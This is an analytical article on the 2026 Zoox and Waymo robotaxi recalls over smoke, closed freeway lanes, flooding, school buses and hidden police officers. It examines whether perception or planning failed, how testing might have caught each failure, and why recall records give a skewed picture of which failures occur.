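On June 20, 2026, an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, came to heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), nobody had yet put out traffic cones. The vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. A correction to Barmann's *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire* (2026) notes that this guidance is not the same as remote control.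 First responders then blocked two of the three lanes with cones. Zoox identified no injuries. The filing doesn't name the city, but The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the fire in Las Vegas.

According to Zoox's filing, the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations. Zoox left the field for the cause empty and did not mention cameras or lidar. At least three explanations are possible. The sensors may have missed the smoke, the software may have detected it but classified it as something harmless, such as steam, or the planner may have driven on although perception was correct. The late braking suggests that the car detected something once it was inside the smoke, but that could have been a fire engine or a person as easily as the smoke itself. In a summary quoted by Barmann, NHTSA describes a failure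 to detect smoke. That would make it a perception failure, but the summary appears to be based on Zoox's report and so adds no independent evidence.

Zoox told NHTSA in the first version of its report, on July 8, that it had strengthened its existing measures for keeping vehicles away from active fires. On July 15 it released new software to all 105 affected vehicles. In the filing, Zoox describes the update as improving an existing ability to detect and respond to smoke, so its engineers had evidently considered smoke before the incident.

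Zoox also reviewed its records and found no other event of this kind, but its fleet is too small for that to show the problem is rare. If all 105 vehicles drove every day from April 23, when the affected software was released, to July 8, they accumulated about 8,000 vehicle-days. Given one event in that time, the 95% confidence interval for a fleet of 3,871 vehicles in similar conditions runs from one such incident every 12 weeks to nearly three a day.

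### Ramp signs in Phoenix and cones in the Bay Area

Alphabet's Waymo runs a much larger fleet. It opened freeway rides to the public in three areas in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. The first closed-freeway events in its recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), happened in Phoenix the following April, when one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones that marked the closure.

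Waymo says the Bay Area entries happened because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards (a planning failure) "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone (a perception failure). Waymo doesn't specify in the filing which explanation applied to which car. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car became erratic where lanes were merging. This fits the first explanation, but a passenger can't tell whether the software had recognised the construction zone.

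The Phoenix entries are clearer, since Waymo states that the cars did not recognise the signs. Mapping was probably also involved. The road authorities had planned these closures, so the cars could have had the information before they set off, and one of Waymo's later changes was to identify planned closures better.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. By June 29, Waymo had updated every vehicle capable of driverless operation. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. It also responds better to emergency vehicles in these zones. Because the update changes both perception and planning, we can't tell from it which had failed.

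Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. All the cars run much the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next one to reach it is likely to do the same. The filing doesn't show whether the cars used the same ramps, but the 13 entries may come from only a few road layouts. If so, a single accurate simulation of each layout would probably have exposed the failure.

### Eleven more entries in the autumn

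Closed-lane incidents continued after the June remedy. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. On November 6, it updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. The November 9 incidents, in which three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed, came after that update.

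Starting November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV cited cars repeatedly entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures, and a car that tried to pass highway patrol officers while they were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo then suspended freeway rides nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a remedy in late November.

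The dates matter for judging the November 6 update. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV dated an entry by three cars near Burlingame to November 5. If this is a separate event from the one on November 9, the update failed within days. If it is the same event and the DMV's date is right, the cars entered before the update, so their entry is not evidence of whether the update worked.

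It is also hard to tell whether the June remedy helped. The two reported clusters are similar in size, with 13 entries in 38 days in spring and 11 in 40 days in autumn. But Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the first period and had more vehicles in the second. A fair comparison would need the number of entries per closure that the cars encountered.

### Hazards the cars had already detected

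In other incidents, the cars detected the hazard but responded wrongly. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo (in San Antonio, according to Transport Topics) came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on.

This is mainly a planning failure, because a cautious planner would have stopped as soon as it had that information. Perception may still have contributed, since knowing the water's depth would have made the decision easier. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. In May, after those limits took effect, another Waymo was reportedly stuck in floodwater in Atlanta for almost an hour (CarScoops, *Waymo's Self-Driving Brain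 Can't Spot A Closed Freeway*).

Waymo's cars had a similar problem with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a bus with flashing red lights but moved off before the lights went out. The cars must have recognised that they had to stop, so the fault was more likely in planning than in perception, though losing sight of the lights could have had the same effect. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into the repair, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the repair.

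Waymo's second recall in November followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The car needed to keep the instruction in memory, much as most of the production cars in Wang and colleagues' tests did with signs. Better detection would not have helped, because no sensor could have detected the officer at that moment.

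Zoox's earlier recalls include clearer cases of failure in a single part of the system. The recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) concerned a perception failure in which vehicles lose track of a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user right beside them. Zoox considered this highly unlikely while the vehicle was moving. In another recall in March 2025, Zoox told NHTSA that its software may have wrongly anticipated a collision, which is a prediction failure, and braked too hard.

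### Could testing have found these failures?

The smoke, freeway and flood filings don't describe any tests done before the incidents, so the answers in this table are inferred from what the cars did and what the companies changed.

| Condition | Had experts probably named it? | What a sweep would have had to vary | What an adversarial search would have needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke over a fire scene | Yes | Smoke density, with and without cones | Realistic smoke in every sensor the car uses |
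| Closed freeway lane | Yes | Position of the cones together with a second hazard | Movable cones, signs and traffic |
| Flooded fast road | Yes | Water together with the speed limit | A planner that receives "water detected" as input |
| School bus | Yes | How long the lights keep flashing | A bus whose lights the search can time |
| Officer briefly hidden | Hand signals yes, the gap perhaps not | How long the officer is out of view | A way to remove the officer from the detections |

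The cars already responded in part to most of these conditions, which is evidence that experts had named them. Zoox's software had some ability to detect smoke, and Waymo's cars slowed for water and stopped for buses. Trouble near emergency scenes had also been publicly known for years. Streetsblog (2023) described a Cruise robotaxi that stopped in the street a block from a mass shooting in San Francisco, so first responders had to drive around it.

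On July 8, 2026, the day Zoox first filed its report, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers about cars that failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. In the letter, NHTSA calls this a "functional insufficiency", the term ISO 21448 uses for such weaknesses, and rejects the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) describes Waymo as the letter's real target. Zoox's safety committee had decided on its recall the day before, so the letter did not prompt it, although the company had been in talks with NHTSA since late June.

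A test needs more detail than a hazard's name. "Fire scene" might lead a tester to simulate a fire engine, smoke and cones. A car that ignores smoke could still pass by stopping for the cones. The San Antonio failure required both water and a fast road, since the recall concerns only higher-speed roads. Testing different water depths on residential streets might have found nothing. In the school bus case, the car failed after it had stopped, so a test that ended at the stop would have recorded a pass.

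Adversarial search would have been easiest to apply to the case of the hidden officer. A tester could adapt Sadeghi and colleagues' search for the shortest harmful gap in detection to find the shortest time the officer must go undetected before a car drives off. It needs no realistic images of a person waving, because it changes the detections directly. A tester could test the flood case in the same way.

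If perception was at fault, the failure involving smoke would have been the hardest to find by searching. CARLA can fill a scene with fog, as in the stop sign tests at NIST, but a smoke plume has an edge, drifts with the wind and may hide things from only one angle. Smoke also affects cameras and lidar differently. A search that simulates smoke crudely could produce failures that would never happen on the road, or miss the one that did happen.

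A list like GOBI's could also include more specific entries drawn from these incidents, such as "fire scene before anyone has put out cones" and "officer hidden while a stop signal is in force".

### What the companies publish about rare cases

Waymo says it expands into new cities in several steps, including closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to Paoletto. Potter reports that the company continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel while its freeway service is suspended. The smoke, freeway and flood filings don't mention simulation, so it is unclear from them whether anyone had simulated the conditions that led to the recalls. They also don't include a count of the failures that the companies found before release.

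Waymo's Field Safety Committee did not begin reviewing the single entry of April 11 until it met on April 20, the day after five more entries in Phoenix. It met again on May 19, the day after seven entries in the Bay Area. A single strange event is easy to mistake for a fluke, and a fleet that shares its software can repeat it many times before anyone recognizes the problem. Zoox released new software 25 days after its single incident.

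Waymo's best-known safety figures compare its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. By its own count, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. These figures are relevant to whether the service makes roads safer overall, but they can't show whether the company finds rare failures. The 11 closed-lane entries in autumn caused no collisions, so they didn't affect either figure.

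### Which failures reach the public

The public learns about almost none of the failures that a company catches in testing, so the number of recalls alone doesn't show how good that testing is. A company with five recalls for failures it missed might have caught five others, or thousands.

A rough formula shows what else shapes the record. The chance that failure mode $i$ becomes public is about

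$$P_i = (1-t_i)\,\big(1-e^{-\lambda_i M}\big)\,r_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the chance that testing catches it, $\lambda_i$ is how often it occurs per kilometre in service, $M$ is the distance the fleet has driven, and $r_i$ is the chance that the public learns of it once it has occurred.

The first factor can make the less common kind of failure look like the more common one. Suppose a new system has 80 failure modes in perception and 20 in planning, and testing catches 95% of the first kind and half of the second. Four perception failures and ten planning failures remain. If the other factors are equal, 71% of the failures that become public will concern planning, although perception started with four times as many. The flood and school bus recalls therefore don't show that planning is the weaker part of these systems.

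The second factor grows with use. A failure that occurs on average once every 10 million kilometres has a 10% chance of appearing in the first million kilometres and a 63% chance of appearing in the first 10 million. The number of Waymo vehicles covered by recalls of its fifth- and sixth-generation systems rose from 3,791 in the spring to 4,488 in November. A growing fleet will reveal more failures even if the software gets no worse. Freeway failures could hardly have appeared in public service before freeway rides began.

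The third factor favours failures that are dramatic or easy to film. The attempt to pass the highway patrol became widely known because another driver recorded it. NHTSA counted four collisions in its investigation of Zoox, and the federal crash-reporting order did not require the company to report one of them. All affected vehicles had the software update that fixed the problem by November 7, 2024, four months before Zoox filed the recall. Remote employees can also resolve a situation before anyone outside the company notices. Markey (2026), a US senator who investigated these remote operations, called the industry "deeply opaque" about its reliance on them.

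This uncertainty matters less for failures that return after a repair, because by then the company knows about the failure mode, has chosen a remedy and has strong reason to test it. The closed-lane entries after June and the school bus violations after the update therefore show more about the limits of testing than the first incidents did. They suggest that the repairs covered too narrow a set of cases, as retraining did for Alcorn and colleagues' network.

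Outsiders could judge testing better if companies published the failures they found before release and the number of scenarios they tried. NHTSA announced in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it has begun to develop performance standards for automated vehicles. If these standards include common tests with published results, outsiders would see some of the failures that companies now keep private.
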